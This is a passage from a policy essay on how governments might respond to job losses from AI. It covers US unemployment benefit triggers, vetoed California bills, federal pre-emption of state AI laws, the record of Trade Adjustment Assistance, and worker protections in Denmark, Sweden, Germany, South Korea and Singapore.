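The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is 0.9% of the labour force. Even if that many people became unemployed at once, the unemployment rate would rise only to 4.9%, below every step in the table.

The 2025 bill also had a much more sensitive trigger. It would have added 13 weeks of benefits whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months, which at present would take about 850,000 more unemployed people. A sudden loss of 1.5 million jobs would activate the trigger, but the same loss spread over three and a half years would add only about a quarter of a point a year to the rate and never activate it. People who take other work, as the graduate did, would not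 add to the rate.

Job losses in a single occupation would also be hard to detect in the national unemployment rate. If an occupation employed 2 million people and 30% of them lost their jobs within a year, the rate would rise by only 0.35 percentage points, even if none of those 600,000 people found other work. But the 2025 bill also used state rates, so a state where many of them lived might still reach the 5.5% threshold.

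#### Who could claim

A trigger that gives existing claimants extra weeks of benefits does not help people who are ineligible. Wyden's new bill would still require a minimum amount of previous work for ordinary benefits, so a graduate who had never worked could not claim them.

Both versions of the bill therefore include a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary insurance misses. The 2025 version offered $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, and explicitly covered people entering the labour force for the first time. They had to be looking for work and be at least 19 or have finished high school. The Senate Finance Committee says the new bill's allowance is also meant to ensure that "no one falls through the cracks". An allowance like the 2025 one would have supported the graduate during the search for a first job, but stopped once the graduate was working full-time in the shop.

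This allowance would be permanent and would not require high unemployment to begin. For the workers AI has affected most so far, it may be worth more than the widely reported 52 weeks.

#### Other kinds of trigger

Legislators could tie extra help to a fall in entry-level hiring instead of the unemployment rate. That would fit the present pattern better, but hiring also falls when interest rates rise or fewer people leave their jobs.

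Transition Wages would avoid this problem by assessing each worker individually. A developer could qualify even when unemployment was low by showing that AI was responsible for the job loss. National triggers need no such proof, but they miss people whose job losses are too scattered to affect the national figures. A scheme could use both, and pay ordinary benefits to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause.

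### What states have enacted and vetoed

Some state legislatures have passed stronger restrictions than Congress has seriously considered, but governors have blocked several of the most important ones. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed bills that a Democratic legislature had passed.

#### Driverless trucks

In 2023 California legislators voted to require a trained human driver in every self-driving truck weighing more than about five tons. The bill passed 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate. It would have directly protected truck drivers' jobs, because a company has little reason to buy a driverless truck if it must still pay someone to sit in it.

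Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's vehicle regulators already had the power to keep such trucks safe and were working on rules. He told the state's labour agency to look for ways to reduce the harm to drivers' employment. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, accused the state of siding with technology companies at the expense of safety and jobs. Newsom also vetoed a similar bill that legislators passed in 2024.

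Both votes in 2023 far exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature didn't try to override, and it hasn't overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Many members of the majority may have been happy to vote for a bill that unions wanted while expecting Newsom to veto it, so the votes are weaker evidence of support for workers than they look.

#### Software as a manager

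SB 7, often called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required California employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them. It would also have stopped employers from relying only on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and required a person to review the decision.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He agreed that employers could misuse these systems, but objected that the notice rules would apply to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Employers could have had to give the same sort of notice for a scheduling program as for software that recommended dismissals. He also pointed to new state privacy rules that address some of the same issues. The California Labor Federation, which sponsored the bill, argued that workers should not lose their livelihoods over a computer's decision that no person had properly checked.

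Newsom's objection to SB 7's notice rules is reasonable, but it supports a narrower bill and applies much less to the requirement for human review of dismissals. Employers' groups campaigned against the bill and benefited from the veto. As with the truck bills, we don't know whether Newsom would have signed it without their opposition, so this doesn't show capture.

SB 7 would have helped a warehouse worker wrongly marked as slow by software, but it would have done little for a developer replaced by software. A manager could have reviewed the layoff, confirmed that the developer was no longer needed, and gone ahead with it.

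#### Protection for particular occupations

Some states have passed laws that limit the replacement of workers by AI, mostly for small, well-defined groups. California passed a law in 2024 that requires community college courses to have a human instructor. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, though therapists may use them for administrative work. A New York law from December 2024 restricts how state agencies use automated decision systems and protects existing state employees from being displaced by them.

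These laws fit the earlier prediction that organised occupations would find it easier to protect themselves than to win insurance for everyone. Teachers and public employees have strong unions, and therapists have licences and professional associations. No comparable law protects software developers. But legislators also had reasons to act that were unrelated to jobs, such as the danger of a chatbot giving bad advice to a suicidal patient.

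#### Incentives for employers

States have found it easier to pay companies than to restrict them. In 2024, New Jersey set aside up to $500 million in tax credits for AI companies and data centres that invest at least $100 million and create at least 100 jobs. The job requirement does not account for any jobs that these companies' customers cut by using their products.

Virginia has a much larger scheme, which exempts data centres from sales tax. The exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state's legislative auditors. They also found that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running.

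Ohio's TechCred programme reimburses employers up to $2,000 for each short technology qualification that an employee earns. A software developer could learn to work with AI this way, but only if their employer wants to keep them and applies for the money.

### Attempts to override state laws

State laws would protect workers much less if the federal government could override them. Supporters of federal pre-emption argue that 50 sets of AI rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and would slow the US in its competition with China. Opponents reply that Congress has passed almost no AI rules of its own, so overriding state laws would often leave no rules in place.

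In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also requested a proposal for a national law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The order did not list protection for private-sector workers as an exception.

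The order does not cancel any state law, because a president can't do that alone. The administration has to persuade a court that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still discourage a state from acting. General employment laws would be harder to attack. If New York gave every laid-off worker 120 days' notice instead of 90, the developer would benefit, and the law wouldn't have to mention AI.

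Congress could override state laws much more securely, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In 2025 some AI companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill but gave up. After the White House published a legislative framework in 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced a bill to enact nearly all of it, according to CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*.

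More recent proposals offer something in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override them for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), though a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

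If a federal law overrode only state rules on how companies build and test advanced models, New York could keep its question on layoff notices and California could still pass a new version of SB 7. If it overrode every state law that regulates the use of AI, it could end New York's question and block California's bill.

### What the new Congress could change

The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, predicted before the midterms that the White House framework would have almost no chance if Democrats won either chamber. Democrats won both, so a broad federal override of state laws without strong conditions now looks unlikely. That protects the states' power to legislate, but it doesn't make governors more likely to sign what their legislatures pass.

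Democrats will control the committees from January 2027. Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee, where Blake had expected the unemployment bill to struggle under Republicans. The bill could now get a hearing and a vote. The new majorities can also, without the president's agreement, demand documents from AI companies and question their executives.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats could avoid that threshold for taxes and benefits by using the budget process, which needs only a simple majority. But President Trump could veto the result, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

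Democrats could get around this in two ways. They could put a smaller measure, such as a jobseeker's allowance, into a spending bill that the president does not want to veto, or they could offer him limited pre-emption in return for help for workers. The second would be risky, because a national law might stop states from regulating AI in the workplace long after Congress had cut the benefits Democrats got in exchange.

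Public opinion might also persuade some Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 that Blake cites, nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI very or extremely important. But the poll didn't cover any particular tax or benefit, and the midterm results gave few politicians reason to think they would lose their seats over this issue.

### Whether to wait for better data

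There is a good argument for measuring AI's effects on jobs before responding to them. Experts who spoke to senators in July expected AI to change workers' tasks more than cause mass unemployment, according to Roll Call. If they are right, a large public jobs programme would address the wrong problem. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste resources. For example, a state that retrained thousands of office workers to write code in 2022 would have sent many of them into one of the occupations where AI later improved fastest.

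But employers can go on replacing staff while legislators wait, and the delay can be long. If Congress passed a reporting law in 2027, the first good figures arrived in 2028, legislators agreed on benefits in 2029, and states had a year to adjust their systems, the new benefits would start in 2030. A developer laid off in early 2027 with 26 weeks of benefits would have used them up more than two years earlier.

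Congress's record does not suggest that it will move faster. A bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI policy in May 2024. Nearly two years later, the Senate had still not considered comprehensive legislation, according to a statement on the Economic Policy Institute's website. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

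How much evidence legislators need depends on what they want to do. It makes sense to ask for strong evidence before banning the use of AI for some kind of work, because if the threat turned out to be small, customers would pay more and useful technology would go unused for little benefit. A special benefit for people displaced by AI also needs a workable way to identify them. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close links to unions, mentions this difficulty in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* and adds that a separate AI programme would depend on Congress to keep renewing it.

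Legislators need much less evidence about AI to decide whether to improve ordinary unemployment insurance. Spending on workers displaced by AI would rise only as more of them claimed benefits, and the payments would already be in place if many lost their jobs. Employers or taxpayers would have to pay more for everyone who loses a job for any reason, and economists generally find that more generous benefits lead people to stay out of work somewhat longer. But legislators can estimate both effects from decades of experience with unemployment insurance, and better data on AI would not change those estimates much.

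## What earlier programmes for displaced workers delivered

A law to help displaced workers can pass and still reach few of them. The hopeful argument's fifth premise is that help arrives soon enough, and is large enough, to matter. The United States' experience with such help dates from 1962, when Congress promised it to workers who lost their jobs to machines and to those who lost them to imports.

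### Compensation in principle and in practice

When a change raises a country's total income, the people who gain could in principle compensate everyone who loses and still be better off. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the economist Nicholas Kaldor made this point about tariff cuts in 1939. Jackson and Kanik (2026) make the same point about AI in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. In their model, some workers do tasks that AI can take over, some can build AI, and the rest, such as nurses, do neither. This last group's pay rises in line with total output, so we can leave them out.

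The table uses Jackson and Kanik's formulas with invented numbers. There are as many replaceable workers as builders, and each group starts with total pay of 50. AI productivity is the number of replaceable workers whose tasks one builder's AI can do. At a productivity of 1, AI costs as much as the workers, so firms have no reason to use it.

| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Tax on builders that restores the others to 50 | Tax on builders that shares output equally |
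|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 212.5 | 12.5 | 200 | about 19% | about 47% |

When productivity rises to 4, the replaceable workers lose half their pay. A 25% tax on the builders makes up the loss and leaves the builders with 75, still 50% more than they started with. If AI keeps improving, the tax needed to prevent losses eventually falls because the builders are so much richer, but the tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising.

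The builders have no financial reason to make this payment voluntarily, since they have 100 without the tax and 75 with it. The model makes compensation look easier than it is because it assumes that people work the same amount at any tax rate and that officials can tell the groups apart.

Governments often offer training instead. In the model, a replaceable worker who retrains as a builder with a productivity of 4 earns four times as much. The remaining replaceable workers gain nothing from having fewer competitors, because the extra builders produce more AI to do the work. Training therefore helps the people who complete it but doesn't narrow the pay gap between builders and replaceable workers.

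### The automation programmes of the 1960s

American unemployment rose from 3.9% in 1947 to 5.7% in 1960 and did not return to its earlier level after the recessions of the 1950s (Kremen, *MDTA*). Many people blamed automation. Congress responded with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which offered unemployed workers up to 52 weeks of training. It trained men mostly for jobs such as welding or car repair, and women mostly for office work (Mullin 2022, *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*).

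As unemployment fell below 4% later in the decade, officials gave more of the programme's places to people who had never been ready for a steady job. These people may have needed the help more, but displaced workers no longer had a programme designed mainly for them. Congress replaced the act in 1973. Federal spending on employment and training peaked at just over 0.4% of GDP in the 1970s and had fallen to around 0.1% by the 2010s, well below the level in countries such as Denmark and Germany.

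In 1964 Congress also created a national commission to study automation. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. In its report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that slow growth in demand had caused the high unemployment, and that machines mainly determined which people lost their jobs. It still thought that those people needed much more security, and its proposals included:

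- a public job for anyone who could not find other work, starting with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of $2 billion
- a minimum income for families, perhaps through a negative income tax, which pays people whose incomes fall below a set level
- higher and longer unemployment benefits, with national standards
- free public education for 14 years instead of 12

By the time the commission reported, unemployment had fallen to 3.8% (Conversable Economist, 2014), and the Vietnam War was expected to reduce it further. Federal money paid for many public jobs in the 1970s, until a 1982 law ended most of those schemes, so the claim on the history site Bunk that politicians shelved the proposals "amid economic shifts and political caution" is a little too sweeping. But Congress never set national standards for the level of unemployment benefits, and Senator Wyden's 2026 bill is another attempt to do so.

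The commission's diagnosis was probably right for its time, since unemployment fell quickly once demand grew. But the recovery also removed the pressure to help workers whom machines had displaced. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, about as low as when the commission reported.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lasted much longer. President Kennedy needed the unions' support to cut tariffs, so the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 promised help to workers who lost their jobs because of the cuts. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes the programme as part of a package to secure that support. An early evaluation, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), lists its goals as easing transitions, compensating those harmed and reducing political pressure for protectionism.

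A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency first had to petition the federal government, which investigated whether foreign competition had cost the group their jobs. Individual workers could claim benefits from their state only after the federal government approved the petition. Leibenluft's history of the programme shows that the number who qualified depended heavily on how strictly the government judged the cause of the job losses.

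| Period | Rules and circumstances | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to late 1969 | Imports resulting from trade deals had to be the major cause of the job loss | None of the first 26 petitions |
| 1975–81 | Imports only had to contribute importantly | 1.3 million workers |
| 1981–82 | The Reagan administration judged claims more harshly and Congress cut benefits | Under 15% of claims, against 81% in 1980 |
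| Fiscal year 2010 | Congress had admitted service workers, and the economy was weak | About 280,000 workers |
| Since July 2022 | Authorisation lapsed | None |

The 1981 law also required imports to be at least as important as any other cause of a job loss, according to the Cato Institute, though Congress later returned to the looser test. A steelworker who lost a job partly to imports and partly to a recession could therefore qualify in one year but not in another.

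Workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance often used only part of what it offered. They could receive up to 130 weeks of income support, including ordinary unemployment insurance, but they generally had to be in training to receive support after that insurance ran out. In fiscal year 2021, 95% of participants received job-search help or individual advice, 51% received training and 11% received wage insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Fewer than 1% received money to look for work elsewhere or move.

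#### How the programme lapsed

Congress usually renewed TAA alongside laws that made trade deals easier, and it last did so in 2015. By the time the programme was due to expire, trade deals had lost much of their support in both parties, so there was no trade bargain to include it in. The House passed bills in 2021 and 2022 that would have extended it, but neither extension became law.

After the lapse, even workers whose petitions the government had already approved could no longer claim if they had not lost their jobs before July 2022. They included about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Some of these petitions would have failed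 anyway, and the worker total is based on petitioners' estimates.

Workers displaced by AI have even less to bargain with. A trade deal usually needed votes in Congress, so unions and their allies could demand something in return, but a firm can adopt AI without a vote. The nearest equivalent to a trade deal is federal pre-emption of state AI laws. If Congress ever offers pre-emption in return for help for workers, the history of TAA suggests that the help should be permanent.

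### What reached places hit by Chinese imports

The growth of imports from China after 1990 was the largest test of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that this growth eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

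Comparing these figures directly understates coverage, because the first is a total over several years and the others are annual. At 130,000 workers a year, the programme would take about 15 years to cover 2 million. But it also had to serve people who lost jobs to imports from other countries, and most of the workers it covered did not enter training.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 paper *The China Syndrome* compares how incomes changed in 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. It uses much the same method as the later studies of robots and votes, with Chinese exports to other rich countries as the instrument.

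For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage and salary income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by only about $58 per resident. That is around $90 per working-age adult, so transfers replaced perhaps a sixth of the lost earnings.

TAA, the programme designed for displaced workers, accounted for only about 23 cents of the $58. Disability insurance accounted for $8.40, more than thirty times as much. Unemployment insurance added about $3.40, and much of the rest came from medical programmes, retirement benefits and general income support.

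Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave substantial support to the people it reached. The Department of Labor estimates its average value at $13,000 in training and $23,000 in income support. Its contribution was tiny because so few people in these areas received it.

After the China shock, disability insurance reached far more displaced American workers than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did, but it is a poor substitute for help with finding work. Recipients have to show that a health condition prevents them from working, and few return to a job. A 58-year-old machinist with a bad back might qualify after a factory closes, but a healthy 30-year-old software developer would not. If AI mainly displaces younger office workers, disability insurance will do little for them.

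### Whether assistance helped the people who got it

The best-known official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar unemployed workers who did not take part. After four years, the participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the pay they missed while training. The estimated net loss to society, including the cost of government services, was $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this result to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

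Two workers can look alike in the data and still have different prospects. Someone whose whole town depended on a factory that closed may be more likely to enter TAA and also less likely to find work without it. Comparing participants with non-participants would then make TAA look less effective than it was, because participants already had worse prospects.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) gets around this problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to different government investigators. Some investigators approved petitions much more readily than others, even within the same industry, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one approves 60%. If the lenient investigator's workers later earn $10,000 more on average, and only the extra 20 percentage points of approvals can explain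 the difference, then approval raised the earnings of the workers affected by an average of $50,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.20).

Hyman estimated that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job prospects. The earnings gains faded only in states where training was short.

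Hyman followed workers for ten years, long enough for gains from training to appear, while the official evaluation followed workers for only four, around the Great Recession. Hyman's comparison is also less likely to be distorted by hidden differences between workers. But it measures the effect of approval in borderline cases, where the decision could depend on which investigator handled the petition. Workers with very strong or very weak petitions might have benefited more or less.

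Evidence on other training programmes is less encouraging. A 2016 survey by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, which Mullin summarises, found that a large federal programme raised the earnings of adults in general but did dislocated workers more harm than good. Experienced workers may lose more by spending months in a classroom because they give up higher wages. Hyman's results depended partly on workers moving to industries with better prospects, which will be harder to identify if AI is changing many occupations at once.

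#### Wage insurance

The evidence on wage insurance is more encouraging. From 2009, TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the difference in pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year, or $8,000 altogether.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, who should otherwise have been very similar. Leibenluft reports that eligibility raised total earnings over four years by $18,000 and the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the two years after displacement, before the effect on employment faded. The researchers concluded that the scheme paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits.

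A scheme like this suits a developer who can find other work only at lower pay. But the TAA version excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so a developer who went from $130,000 to $80,000 would have got nothing. Such schemes also can't help someone who finds no job. The results for workers around 50 may not hold for people in their twenties.

### Whether help changes votes

If assistance makes voters less angry, politicians have an electoral reason to provide it. Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 US presidential election and found that voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had turned down a greater share of the workers who applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

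Other research that Leibenluft reviews supports the same conclusion. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found fewer requests for tariff protection in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher approval rates for TAA petitions.

These results could mean that help reduced anger, or that rejection increased it. If rejection increased it, a government that creates a programme and then turns most applicants away might do worse politically than one that never promised anything. Places with many rejected petitions may also differ from others in ways that affect votes. Margalit checked that the government had not rejected more claims in Democratic areas, but comparing lenient and strict investigators, as Hyman did for earnings, would be a stronger test.

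Even if helping displaced workers wins votes, that was not enough to save Trade Adjustment Assistance. Its beneficiaries were few and scattered, and many union leaders called it "burial insurance" because they would rather have kept the jobs. Threatened workers in the surveys on AI similarly preferred restriction to compensation.

### Proving that a machine caused a layoff

A programme only for people displaced by AI would have to test whether AI caused each job loss, as TAA did for trade. Trade at least leaves evidence, since customs officials count imports, an investigator can ask a factory's customers whether they have switched to a foreign supplier, and everyone can see when a plant moves to Mexico. Even so, for nearly seven years the government rejected every TAA petition it considered.

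Software leaves much less evidence outside the firm that uses it. It usually takes over some of each employee's tasks, and a manager may cut staff months later, when sales are also weak. The employer knows most about why the jobs were cut but may prefer not to say, as the answers on New York's layoff notices suggest.

A firm may cut jobs because of AI without using AI itself. If a translation agency's clients start translating their own documents with a chatbot, the agency will lose business and lay off translators. An investigator who checked only the agency's software would conclude that AI did not contribute to the layoffs.

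The Century Foundation has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to automation. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, and officials would use it together with information about the particular job loss to decide who qualifies. This would be quicker than investigating every layoff from the beginning, but the list would show which occupations are exposed to automation, not which workers lost their jobs because of it. It could admit a developer whose employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons and miss workers in occupations that AI had only recently begun to affect. Officials would have to update the list as the technology changed.

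The alternative is to help everyone who loses a job. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and improving unemployment benefits for all workers. Leibenluft favours a similar approach for AI, with extra support for people who suffer unusual harm. This would avoid giving a well-paid professional more money than a cleaner simply because a machine took the professional's job.

Helping all displaced workers costs more than helping only those displaced by AI, if the help is equally generous. About 7.4 million Americans were displaced from their jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year. Giving each of them the $36,000 that TAA provided on average in training and income support would cost about $89 billion a year. If AI caused a tenth of the losses, a perfectly targeted scheme would cost about $9 billion a year. But no scheme could target that precisely,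 and some of the savings would come from denying help to workers whom AI had displaced.

If either approach requires a layoff, it doesn't help people who never had the job. Kremen recounts that during congressional hearings on automation in the 1950s and 1960, Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that the displaced worker "is the one who is not hired". A graduate who was never hired has no former employer to name on a petition. To help that graduate, a programme would have to base eligibility on current income or lack of work, as the commission's minimum income and public jobs would have done.

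## Why unions and welfare states change the response

Danish graduates who have never had a job can usually claim unemployment benefits if they join an insurance fund soon after finishing their studies, while their American counterparts can't. Both countries are democracies, so democracy doesn't make the gaps in American help inevitable. They may have more to do with weak unions, what employers want, or how earlier governments designed benefits.

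### Two explanations for generous welfare states

One worker has much less political influence than an employer, but workers can make up for this by acting together. According to power resources theory, this is why countries with strong unions and left-wing parties have more generous welfare states. Iversen and Soskice (2009) note that researchers in this tradition also stress alliances with the middle classes. Campillo and Sola (2020), in *Power Resources Theory*, call the theory one of the dominant approaches to studying post-war welfare states, but add that scholars increasingly question how much it explains.

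Other researchers think that employers often wanted these protections too, because they needed workers with specialised skills. Suppose a worker can learn a general skill that pays $50,000 a year anywhere, or a skill that only one manufacturer uses and that pays $60,000. If there is a 20% chance that the manufacturer will cut the job and leave the worker without pay for a year, the specialised skill pays only $48,000 on average (0.80 × $60,000), so the worker has no financial reason to learn it.

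An unemployment benefit of half the old wage raises the worker's average income to $54,000, which is enough for the manufacturer to attract a skilled worker. The manufacturer could offer higher pay instead, but someone who dislikes risk would want more than $62,500. Software companies have little reason to support better benefits under this argument, since programmers can take most of their skills to another firm.

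In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) replies that employers have often opposed welfare state expansion, sometimes consented to it, and very rarely led it. Danish history offers some support. In *Danish Flexicurity*, Kreiner and Svarer (2022) describe an 1899 dispute that lasted more than 100 days, during which employers locked out over half of all organised workers. In the settlement, employers accepted workers' right to organise, and unions accepted employers' right to manage. But this deal was about unions and management, so it doesn't show who later wanted unemployment insurance.

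A simple comparison of countries can't settle the matter either. About 66% of Danish workers belong to unions, compared with 10% of Americans. But Danish unions have traditionally run the unemployment insurance funds, which gives people a reason to join, so high membership may be partly a result of the welfare state as well as a cause of it.

Employers can also withdraw their consent to the welfare state. Timo Fleckenstein and Soohyun Christine Lee studied labour market reforms in Sweden, Germany and South Korea. They argue that the main political cause of these reforms was the collapse of the old coalitions behind the welfare state, as employers left them.

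### Arrangements in five countries

The countries below protect workers in very different ways, and two of the five arrangements give workers no money.

| Country | Arrangement | Who pays | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Unemployment insurance with compulsory job placement | Taxpayers and fund members | Fund members who meet the conditions, including many new graduates |
| Sweden | Job security councils | Employers, usually about 0.3% of their wage bill | About 60% of the labour force |
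| Germany | Works councils' access to experts on AI | The employer | Roughly two in five private-sector employees |
| South Korea | A smaller tax credit for automation equipment | Larger companies that buy the equipment | No workers directly |
| Singapore | Subsidised training and temporary income support | Mainly taxpayers | For income support, people on low or middle pay who recently lost a job |

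#### Denmark

Danish firms can dismiss workers almost as easily as American firms can, but Danish workers lose less of their income when they are dismissed. After three months without work, a single person who earned two-thirds of the average wage keeps 83% of their income in Denmark and 57% in the United States. In the third year, when insurance has run out in both countries, other benefits replace up to 67% in Denmark and 8% in the United States. A well-paid software developer in Denmark would keep a smaller share, because Danish unemployment benefits have a ceiling.

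In return, claimants have to meet caseworkers, apply for jobs and take part in placement programmes. The first meeting is within a month. Longer courses and subsidised jobs of up to four months typically start after six months. About 12% of unemployed people lost some benefits in 2021 for not complying.

Denmark spends about 2% of its national income on job placement and retraining, compared with 0.1% in the United States. Kreiner and Svarer calculate that spending 2% would cost the US about $440 billion a year. The Trump administration has proposed a stricter work-search rule that would bring American claimants' duties closer to those in Denmark, but without the Danish spending.

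Generous benefits worked badly in Denmark without the placement programmes. Before a reform in 1994, people could renew their benefits almost indefinitely. Unemployment averaged more than 10% from 1980 to 1994, compared with 4.4% from 2006 to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer attribute most of the improvement to the programmes, though much else in the economy also changed.

Experiments provide better evidence. In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties gave earlier and more intensive help to newly unemployed people born in the first half of the month, with full-time activities for those still out of work after 18 weeks. After ten weeks, about half of this group were still unemployed, compared with about 60% of people born later in the month. The government's net gain was roughly $2,500 per person. Part of the effect came from people finding work before the compulsory activities began, perhaps to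 avoid them.

But some of those people may have taken jobs that others would have got. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier and colleagues, 2018) found that unemployed people in the same counties who didn't get the extra help took longer to find work than before the experiment. It concluded that a national programme could leave the country worse off, even though the experiment looked like a success. This would be a bigger problem in an occupation where AI had reduced vacancies.

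#### Sweden

Swedish job security councils often start helping workers before they leave their old jobs. White-collar workers initiated the first agreement in the 1970s because they thought public employment services did not meet their needs. Unions and employers now run the councils together, and TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* points out that the councils don't depend on the government's budget.

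The council for private-sector manual workers covers around 900,000 people, whether or not they belong to a union. Each eligible worker gets a personal coach, who helps with applications and interviews but doesn't monitor their benefit claims. A fee of 0.3% of pay costs the employer $120 a year for a worker earning $40,000.

Workers need 12 months of continuous employment to qualify for the council's help. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) compared people just above and just below that cut-off. The help had no detectable effect on whether they became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed, or how much they earned over the next two years. But it did lead them to stay longer in their next jobs. By the largest estimate, it raised the chance of staying at least 18 months by 42.5 percentage points.

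That estimate is surprisingly large, and the study's estimates are imprecise. The people in the sample also had short service and had lost their jobs in mass layoffs, many during the financial crisis. They may have needed less help than older, less educated manufacturing workers in rural areas, who suffer most from layoffs according to SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023). Andersson's results are therefore only limited evidence that the coaching helps. OECD's *Back to Work* could still be right about the system as a whole when it credits cooperation between employers and unions for Sweden's relative success with displaced workers.

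#### Germany

German employees can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. Under a law of June 2021, a council that has to assess the introduction or use of AI does not have to show this need, although the two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee. Employers must also tell councils about planned uses of AI in good time.

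If an expert found that software meant to "assist" support staff could handle half of their enquiries, the council still couldn't veto it for that reason. It has stronger rights over technology that can monitor employees, which generally needs its consent. It can also often force a larger employer planning major job cuts to agree a *social plan*, which usually includes severance pay.

These rights have limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, partly because the company couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a works council, though those that do tend to be large.

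There is little evidence on whether the right to an AI expert has saved jobs or improved severance terms. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed research on employee representation more generally and found that representation had close to zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. Access to an expert probably won't achieve much more than the underlying rights allow.

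#### South Korea and Singapore

In 2017 the South Korean government decided to cut a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity. The change is often called the world's first robot tax, though it reduced a subsidy. It lowered the credit from 3% to 1% of the equipment's cost for large companies and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones. Small companies kept their 7% credit.

For a large company, the cut in the credit made a $100 robot $2 more expensive, which is slightly less than the value of the immediate deduction that the US made permanent in 2025. The money didn't go to displaced workers, and the government raised the credit again within three years. South Korean manufacturers had about 710 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2017 and just over 1,000 in 2023, more than in any other country. They might have installed even more with the old credit, but a 2% price increase was unlikely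 to stop many purchases.

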